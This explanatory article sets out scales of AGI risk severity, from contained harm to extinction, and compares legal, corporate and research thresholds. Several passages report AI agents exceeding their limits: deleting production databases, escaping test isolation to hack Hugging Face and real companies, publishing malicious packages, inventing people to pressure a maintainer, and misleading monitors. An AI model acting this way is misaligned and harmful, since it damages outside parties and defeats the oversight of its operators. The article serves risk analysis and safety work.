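# Levels of Risk from Artificial General Intelligence: Severity, Likelihood and Priority

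## What a level of risk is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The harms that researchers expect from AGI, and from the less general systems that lead up to it, range from a brief setback for one company to human extinction. A level of risk is a position on a scale of these harms. Three cases, one real and two hypothetical, illustrate the range.

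On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, meaning a program that plans and acts with little human oversight, deleted the data of PocketOS, a small firm that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent was a coding tool called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it wiped the live database and the backups with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway then stepped in, and PC Gamer reported that the incident ended well.

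Now suppose that someone uses AI to help make a pathogen and releases it, starting a pandemic that kills millions. Nobody has done this, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a major AI-enabled biological attack as possible "within months or years". Civilisation has survived pandemics before, including the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people according to Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

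Finally, suppose that AI systems come to make the decisions that steer civilisation, and that people can never regain that power. This could happen without anyone dying, and people might even live comfortably. But no later generation could correct the mistake, which makes this case worse than the pandemic in one respect, even if it is milder in every other.

### Risk, severity and likelihood

Definitions of AGI differ in how much a system must be able to do and how independently it must do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and a large international group of experts, describes a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The Singapore document requires only that a system can do most cognitive work, but adds that it would be highly autonomous and could do most economically valuable remote work. Autonomy matters for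 harm because it determines how much a system can do before anyone checks.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Severity covers how many people a harm affects, how badly, and for how long. Likelihood is the probability of a stated outcome within a stated period, under stated assumptions. All three qualifications are necessary because the meaning of a 5 per cent chance of extinction depends on whether it covers the next decade or the next thousand years, and on whether it assumes that somebody builds AGI.

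Analysts often multiply severity by likelihood to get an expected loss. This figure is useful for some purposes, but it doesn't show how large the harm would be. A certainty of losing 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion both give an expected loss of 1,000 lives, but few people would prepare for them in the same way. Severity therefore needs its own scale, with likelihood judged separately for each level.

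Likelihood in this field is mostly a judgement on incomplete evidence, because there are no past human extinctions to count. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a real risk to humanity's future, because the people who had to decide could not rule out the disaster with the knowledge they had.

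### Why a cause is not a level

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) surveys earlier work and shows that many published classifications sort AI risks by cause. The usual headings are misuse (people deliberately using AI to do harm), misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend), accidents, and competition that pushes companies or states to cut corners. These lists help in choosing safeguards, but they do not rank harms, because one cause can lead to harm at several levels. A criminal with an AI tool may lock up one hospital's computers or start a pandemic. A company that skips tests to release first may ship an agent that wipes a customer's files, or a model that helps somebody build a weapon. Grey and Segerie therefore treat why a risk occurs separately from how bad it can get.

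*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, works this out in detail for a single cause. It takes 12 scenarios from the literature in which people lose control of an AI system and plots each by severity, using economic impact as a stand-in, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The scenarios fall into three groups. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The term "loss of control" therefore covers everything from an inconvenience to extinction. The researchers do not regard the boundaries between groups as exact,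 and they left out human disempowerment as too uncertain to place. As a result, their scale has no place for the third case above, which would fall between disasters that people can still contain and extinction.

A risk's cause does not fully determine its level, partly because the outcome also depends on the state of the world when the cause occurs. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) distinguish a hazard from a society's vulnerabilities and from its exposure, the points at which hazard and vulnerability meet. They suggest that vulnerability and exposure may contribute more than the hazard itself to the collapse of something as complex as a civilisation.

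The same thing is visible on a small scale. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The act was much the same as the deletion at PocketOS, but the result was worse, with months of work lost according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

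### Bostrom's two schemes

The standard way of sorting harms by size comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, which describes the magnitude of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member would suffer, and probability is the best current estimate that the harm will occur. Leaving probability aside, Bostrom drew a table with three sizes of scope (personal, local and global) and two degrees of intensity (endurable and terminal). An endurable harm may be terrible, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, both death and a life sentence in prison count as terminal.

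Bostrom used the term "existential risks" only for those in the global and terminal cell, which would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Whether a risk counts as endurable or terminal depends on whose recovery is considered. A conventional world war is classed as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it, but the same war may be terminal for persecuted groups.

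*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) expands the earlier grid. Severity has three columns: imperceptible, endurable, and crushing (death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). Scope has five rows, including new ones for harms that last for many generations (trans-generational) and harms that affect all or almost all future generations (pan-generational). Bostrom's examples don't involve AI, but AI cases fit the grid fairly easily.

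| Scope | Severity | Bostrom's example | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Crushing | A fatal car crash | A chatbot supports a vulnerable user in a plan for suicide |
| Local | Endurable | A recession in one country | The PocketOS deletion |
| Global | Endurable | Thinning of the ozone layer | Automation causes some years of mass unemployment in most economies |
| Global | Crushing | A short-lived global tyranny | An AI-assisted pandemic kills millions |
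| Pan-generational | Crushing | Existential risk as a class | Humanity permanently loses control of its future |

The pandemic is hard to place on the grid because it has to go in a single column, though it is crushing for those who die and endurable for the billions who survive. Any scale that gives one grade to a whole population has this problem.

*Global catastrophic risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) describes a global catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. On the grid, such a risk has at least global scope and at least endurable severity. An existential risk has the highest level of both, with pan-generational scope and crushing severity. Existential risks are therefore a subset of global catastrophic risks. The 1918 influenza, for example, was a global catastrophe but did not destroy humanity's prospects.

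*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects to the scope axis in the 2008 version of the grid, which already had a trans-generational row. Personal, local and global describe how far a harm reaches, whereas trans-generational describes how long it lasts. The objection seems right. If one country's government used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, the harm would be both local and permanent, and the grid has no cell for that combination. Stix and colleagues avoid this problem by treating persistence separately.

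### Levels of harm, capability and precaution

The word "level" has at least two other common uses in writing about AI, and confusing them leads to real mistakes.

Some scales rank AI systems by what they can do. One by Turchin and Denkenberger, cited by Chin, runs from narrow AI through "young" AI to mature AI. Capability limits the harm a system could do, but the harm it actually does also depends on what it can access. A system with modest abilities and write access to a production server can stop a business from operating, while a far more capable one may hurt nobody if it can only print answers for one mathematician.

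Other scales rank how much care people must take. The European Union's AI Act has four such levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk). *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents drawn from the news, uses these levels to label each incident. Under the Act, "high risk" refers to kinds of uses, such as screening job applicants, that carry heavy legal duties. Courts and regulators can deal with most of the harms in question.

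AI developers have their own scales of precaution, usually called safety frameworks, which commit them to specified measures once a system reaches a specified threshold. These scales may borrow from a scale of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that are also "instantaneous or irremediable" and meet two further conditions. It excludes disasters of any size that unfold slowly and that people could still remedy.

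From here on, "level" means a level of harm.

### A ladder of five levels

There is no standard ranking of harms from AI. Grey and Segerie use three levels: individual and local harms, catastrophes from which humanity can recover, and existential catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses five levels, the highest of which includes both death tolls above one million and threats to humanity's existence. That may be adequate for ranking present-day problems, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a pandemic and a permanent loss of control deserve the same concern. The scale below has more levels for the most severe harms, and a question separates each level from the next.

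| Level | What happens | The question that divides it from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contained harm | Existing institutions stop the harm and repair it | Can they stop it? If not, the harm is at level 2 or above |
| 2. Recoverable catastrophe | Mass death or damage, after which civilisation can recover | Can the world recover? If not, level 3 or above |
| 3. Permanent loss without extinction | People survive but permanently lose control over their future, or the capacity to rebuild civilisation | Does anyone survive? If not, level 4 or above |
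| 4. Extinction | All humans die | Is the future that follows worse than none? If so, level 5 |
| 5. Outcome worse than extinction | A lasting future dominated by suffering, often called an s-risk | |

Levels 3 to 5 together make up existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential.

A level of risk describes the effect on the world as a whole, not on the victim. The Swedish producers may never get their season back, and a death cannot be undone, but both are level 1 as long as the institutions around them can stop the harm and keep it from spreading. Headlines are a poor guide to the level. An agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, and this was a level 1 incident even though the July 2025 report in Fortune (2025) included the words "catastrophic failure".

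The question about suffering must be asked separately because it does not depend on whether humans survive. Grey and Segerie describe futures in which trillions of artificial minds suffer, which could happen after human extinction or alongside living people. The question therefore applies to every permanent outcome, including those that would otherwise be at level 3. Bostrom says in a note that the severity axis of his grid could be extended to include a "hellish" column, for states much worse than death, but he does not explore the idea.

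Whether a life is worse than no life is a value judgement, unlike whether anyone is alive, which is a matter of fact. Level 3 also depends on value judgements. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines extinction and permanent technological stagnation in descriptive terms, but he acknowledges that identifying a "flawed realisation", a technologically advanced future that wastes most of its potential, requires a judgement about what would have been better. Two people who agree on every fact about a future under AI rule could therefore place it at different levels, or disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

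### The objection that the endpoints do not form a line

The most serious challenge to any such ladder comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which argues that existential catastrophe is a family of endpoints, not a linear scale of damage. The paper describes a future by three separate features: whether humans are biologically alive, whether they can sustain a civilisation, and whether they have meaningful influence over where it goes. Permanent loss of the first is extinction, of the second irreversible collapse, and of the third permanent disempowerment.

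The three features can vary independently. A large and healthy population might have permanently lost all influence over its future, while the few survivors of a terrible war might still be able to recover. The war would rank as worse by deaths but less bad by the loss of future prospects. The endpoints also need not occur in sequence. Extinction could happen without a prior collapse, and disempowerment could result from years of sensible-looking delegation without any disaster.

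The endpoints can also overlap, which affects the chance that at least one occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard carries a 10 per cent chance of each. The chance of at least one is 10 per cent if the three always occur together and 30 per cent if no two ever do. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint, which would assume that the endpoints are independent.

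The objection is correct about the upper half of the ladder. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 cannot represent equal steps or successive stages of a disaster. Level 3 covers both a comfortable but powerless population and a few bands of survivors who can never rebuild, although the two would call for quite different precautions. Ranking extinction above permanent loss is also a convention that some moral views would reject. Bostrom treats the other forms of existential catastrophe as about as serious as extinction, and notes that one existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

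The ladder is still useful, mainly for bookkeeping. Sorting outcomes first by suffering and then by survivors puts every permanent outcome on exactly one level. The likelihoods of levels 3, 4 and 5 can then be added without double counting, provided that the estimates share the same period and assumptions. The ladder also separates level 2 from level 3 by whether recovery remains possible, not by the number of dead. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction, but add that it is hard to observe from the inside, since a society that has not recovered by a given date may only be recovering slowly.

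## How severity is measured and where the lines are drawn

The ladder sorts outcomes by whether the world can recover and whether anyone survives. Most published schemes instead use numerical thresholds, usually a number of deaths and a sum of money, and many call the top category "catastrophic". These thresholds differ so much that a forecast of catastrophe means little unless you know which one the forecaster had in mind.

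### One word, many thresholds

Two American states have defined catastrophic risk from AI in law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

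The 50-person thresholds in California and New York are drafting choices, and legislators roughly halved the original figures within months. An earlier California Assembly analysis gives the threshold as "more than 100 people". In New York, the version of the Act described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) set the threshold for "critical harms" at 100 or more people. The amendment that lowered New York's figure became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

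Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, was published in April 2025. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Two research projects use much higher death thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. Its top category starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion. According to the same study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest on threats to humanity, set its threshold at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of everyone alive.

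| Scheme | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
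| Delphi study | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Catastrophic | About 800 million deaths | None |

The highest death threshold is 16 million times the lowest (800,000,000 / 50). If anything, this understates the gap, because 51 serious injuries meet the legal test without any deaths. The monetary thresholds differ by a factor of a few hundred at most.

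Where either a death toll or a sum of money is enough to qualify, the scheme treats the two as equally serious, so dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied price per death. This is $20 million for the two state laws ($1 billion / 50) and $100,000 for the Delphi study. OpenAI's wording is too loose for an exact figure, but $200 billion and 2,000 deaths would give $100 million. None of these thresholds was written to put a price on a life, and the laws count injuries as well as deaths. Still, a purely financial disaster reaches the top of the Delphi scale far more easily than a deadly one does, and the reverse is true under OpenAI's wording.

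### What the legal definitions miss

The text of the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, sets conditions besides the number of victims. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committed a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
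- evaded the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the acts in California's law as if any one of them would meet the definition. The definition in New York's text, at least, requires both. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

Such conditions suit a rule that courts have to apply, but they don't match the ladder's levels well. A thousand separate accidents with one death each would not qualify as catastrophic in the legal sense, because no single incident passes 50. A peaceful and permanent transfer of power to AI systems is at level 3, among the worst on the ladder, but it would not qualify either, since it need not kill anyone or destroy any property. An explosion that seriously injures 51 people could qualify, although hospitals and courts cope with accidents of that size, which makes it a contained harm at level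 1, the bottom of the ladder.

The Act also sets a much lower threshold for reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and a loss of control counts as one if it causes a single death or bodily injury. This threshold is probably more useful for early warning than the higher one.

### The Delphi rubric

The Delphi study compares 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, so its severity scale has to cover very different harms. Its rubric has five severity levels and ten columns, one for each area of harm. Three of the columns show how it works.

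| Rung | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
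| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The financial scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Rung 5, the highest, originally began at $10 billion, but pilot testing showed that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the bottom of rung 5 to $100 billion but left the top of rung 4 at $10 billion. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, and an AI-caused loss of that size would not fit on any rung.

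Even a loss of $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of annual world output, yet it is in the same severity level as threats to the existence of humanity.

Each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five severity levels to express uncertainty, and the study ranks risks by the average. Very different opinions can produce the same average. An expert who is evenly split between negligible and catastrophic scores a risk at 3, and so does one who is certain that it will cause between 1 and 99 casualties. The study also publishes the full distributions, which are a better guide than the ranking because they show this difference.

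### Putting a price on loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to measure severity on a single scale by converting every outcome into dollars. They began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, then applied three filters.

1. The work had to contain a scenario, either a story of how events unfold or a detailed argument for how an AI system could bring about an outcome.
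2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios did.
3. The outcome had to be concrete enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost. Twelve scenarios passed.

Six of the 12 scenarios use an existing cost estimate, and the other six use a new, rough calculation. In one scenario, a security AI locks out its administrators and severely slows hospitals and ports. The estimated cost of this scenario ranges from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, based on what hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States. The estimate for extinction is $543.5 trillion, the average of $600 trillion, from a 2004 calculation by Posner that values a life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world.

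They then placed each price on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The severity scale is logarithmic, so a $3 billion theft and the end of humanity can appear on the same graph. A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Since $550 trillion is about 10^14.74 dollars, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

For a loss of $1.4 billion, the logarithm is about 9.15, and 100 × 9.15 / 14.74 gives a score of about 62. That loss marks the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues took the threshold from a 2011 risk assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. For $100 billion, where the Delphi study's top level begins, the logarithm is 11 and the score is about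 75.

The same formula gives these scores for some of the priced scenarios:

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial institutions to bribe people | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
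| A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| A pandemic kills 25 to 35 per cent of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict, and none is a Deviation. The examples of Deviation come from real events, such as the Replit database deletion and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without asking its user. Stix and colleagues infer from the empty lower corner of the graph that "loss of control" should not cover such events. That inference is weak because people who write scenarios tend to pick dramatic ones, so the gap may reflect what they find worth describing more than what the term means.

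### One number on two axes

The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, which in principle is its great advantage over a plain count of losses. But the researchers had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both, and every point lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show a worldwide outage that costs trillions but ends in a day as severe and brief, or a small country's permanent dictatorship as limited and lasting. The definitions keep the two ideas distinct, but the data cannot show whether a risk's severity and persistence differ in practice.

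Stix and colleagues defend the shortcut with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That holds within a single kind of event, but it doesn't show that a costly event of one kind is harder to interrupt than a less costly one of another kind.

The logarithm causes a problem at the top of the scale, where extinction scores only 4.4 points above the pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people, despite costing about 4.5 times as much. The harm from the email assistant also costs about 4.5 times as much as the $1.4 billion threshold, so it is the same distance above that threshold. On this scale, the difference between the pandemic and extinction is no larger than the difference between a national-level cyberattack and a rise in anxiety disorders. A reader who cares about future generations would consider the first difference far larger, and most other readers probably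 would too.

Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment, but it still appears in one of the four extinction scenarios. That scenario comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that humanity may permanently lose the ability to determine its own future. Dung considers extinction the most likely form this would take, so the researchers priced the scenario as extinction. Pricing disempowerment itself might have given a worse result, because an economy run by AI systems could grow quickly while people lost all say in it, and a purely economic measure would record the catastrophe as a gain.

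The price filter also shapes the sample by removing 28 of 40 scenarios. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction passes the filter easily because its cost is simple to calculate. All four extinction scenarios have the same price, so they amount to one estimate plotted four times. The number of points in each region doesn't indicate how probable those outcomes are, and the researchers give no likelihoods.

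Stix and colleagues make fairly modest claims about their severity scores, and suggest that later work might measure health or well-being instead of money. Their terms work well for distinguishing a deleted database from a global disaster, but the scores themselves should carry little weight.

### The three degrees on the ladder

Deviation corresponds to level 1. The other two degrees match the levels less closely, because the ladder divides outcomes by whether people can recover, while the taxonomy divides them mainly by the size of the loss.

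| Degree | Level on the ladder | Where the fit breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 1. Contained harm | None of the 12 priced scenarios falls here |
| Bounded | Mostly 2. Recoverable catastrophe | The cheapest cases may be level 1; a collapse that survivors could never reverse would be level 3 |
| Strict | 4. Extinction | The definition could admit levels 3 and 5, but every priced case is extinction |

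A theft of $3 billion is Bounded because it passes the cost threshold, though banks and governments have absorbed larger losses. The pandemic that kills up to 35 per cent of humanity is also Bounded. Whether it belongs at level 2 depends on whether the survivors could rebuild, which can't be determined from its $120 trillion cost. Levels 3 and 5 have no points on the graph, so anyone using it to set priorities might conclude that those levels are nothing to worry about.

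### Why reversibility is hard to measure

Reversibility is harder to measure than deaths and losses, which officials can count, with some error, within months or years. It depends on what people could still do to recover, including people not yet born who may have tools that nobody has now. One successful recovery proves that a harm was reversible, but repeated failures don't prove it permanent, because a later attempt might succeed.

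The PocketOS deletion shows the difficulty. Until the cloud provider stepped in, an outside observer might reasonably have recorded the loss as permanent. Afterwards, the deletion was still the same event, but people knew more about what could be repaired.

Stix and colleagues define a related idea, persistence, which is easier to judge. It is how hard it is to stop an AI system from doing more damage and to halt the process already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, which is different from standing the fallen ones up again. A released virus may be very hard to stop, yet society may still recover after it dies out. An irreversible decision may take only a second, after which there is no process left to stop.

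Timing also makes severity harder to measure. The Delphi study asked about harm up to September 2030. By that date, observers could tell whether a million people had died, but not whether a dictatorship then in power would last for ever, so "lock-in" within five years is a prediction about the centuries after. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control may also have no identifiable starting point, because it can happen gradually.

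Observers can look for partial evidence of whether recovery is likely. At a given date, they can check whether people can still remove those in power or switch off the systems that govern them, and whether enough knowledge and equipment survive to rebuild an industry. This evidence supports a judgement that is less exact than a measurement but much better than a price put on the harm.

### Lock-in and a death toll on one rung

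The Delphi rubric gives a global authoritarian lock-in the same score as a million deaths. The researchers themselves doubt this, and say that lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths. That correction is reasonable, but it requires weighing lives against political freedom, and harm now against harm to every later generation, and data on AI can't settle how to do either.

Putting very different outcomes in the same severity category makes risks harder to compare. Suppose one expert assigns 20 points to catastrophe from AI-enabled fraud, with a $100 billion loss in mind, and another assigns 20 points to catastrophe from concentrated power, with permanent dictatorship in mind. The two risks then look equally likely to end in catastrophe, even though the outcomes are very different. This may have affected the study's published averages. On its scale of 1 to 5, weapons and cyberattacks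 score 3.49, power centralisation 3.47 and false information 3.44. It is hard to know whether experts consider these risks about equally severe or whether the rubric makes them look that way.

The rubric's highest category also spans four levels of the ladder: a loss of $100 billion may be level 1, a million deaths level 2, a permanent dictatorship level 3 and human extinction level 4. The rubric fits level 5 worst, because it has no column for suffering in artificial minds or animals. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column, but many found this difficult. The researchers warn against reading the low scores for AI welfare as a sign that the issue is unimportant.

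Converting every harm into money doesn't solve the problem, as the email assistant shows. In the original scenario, a large part of the population comes to distrust others excessively, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues priced this by assuming that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among American adults, which adds 2.74 million patients with yearly medical costs of $2,305 each. The estimate is careful, but it covers only treatment for anxiety and leaves out the loss of trust that the scenario was meant to illustrate.

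The Delphi study needed some common scale to rank 24 unlike risks, and it says that a better one would require a Delphi study of its own. In the meantime, an easier improvement would be to report deaths, financial losses and political harm separately, and ask experts in each case whether the world could recover. Two people who disagree about how many deaths would be as bad as a dictatorship may well agree that the dictatorship would be permanent, which is enough to place it on the severity ladder.

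## Contained harm and recoverable catastrophe

The line between level 1 and level 2 depends less on the size of the first failure than on whether somebody stops the harm before it spreads through essential systems such as hospitals, electricity and payments. A hospital that loses its computers for a day can send patients to the next hospital, unless that one has lost its computers too. At level 2, the harm has spread faster than the people responsible could contain it, but civilisation can still recover.

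Early detection is therefore very important. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. It also reports finding no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The first kind mostly belongs at level 2, and the second at level 3 or above. Because no response would work once regaining control is impossible, Gruetzemacher argues for limiting in advance what an AI system could attack.

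### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In a typical test, a model has to break into a practice target and find data hidden there. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards that come with released models, to measure what a model could do without them.

The largest breach, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but from May they used a shared software service to exchange messages and get online. In July, agents stuck on their tasks searched outside services for the answers and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded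 four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

The agents gained nothing from the breach. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would accept, but they had read that the published version of the test also checked how a model reached its answer.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own models.

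Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers three cases, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth. In all four, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
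- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning identified the company as real, but it carried on.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

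Meta's case was similar. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) attributes it to a configuration error. A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov that the model had behaved much like those at other companies (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real. Irregular, an outside testing firm, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents.

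The case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, differed because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone.

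### Why the harm stayed contained

All of these incidents were at level 1. In some, barriers outside the model limited the harm: the registry's automatic checks, the maintainer's suspicion and Hugging Face's own defences. In others the model itself stopped, but in the research model's case this may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in its transcript.

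Anthropic also came to view Mythos 5 less favourably after studying it further. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. By September it had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the setting look more real, but this changed the model's behaviour little, and the model stopped only when given unambiguous evidence. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, which seems a better explanation.

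The narrow tasks also limited the damage. Shutting down a hospital would not help a model find a hidden piece of data, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude pursued anything beyond the exercise. This limit would disappear if a criminal set the task or if the quickest solution involved a hospital's systems.

Ordinary safeguards might have prevented most of the harm. OpenAI found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one of Anthropic's internal monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, without the model's reasoning,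 it flagged about 50 per cent of them.

### Five warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a scale for incidents like these. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation
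- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that differs from the intended one
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

They then define five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Warning level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0. Baseline | No sign of the seven behaviours anywhere |
| 1. Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2. Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
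| 3. High | A consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more of the behaviours in one system |
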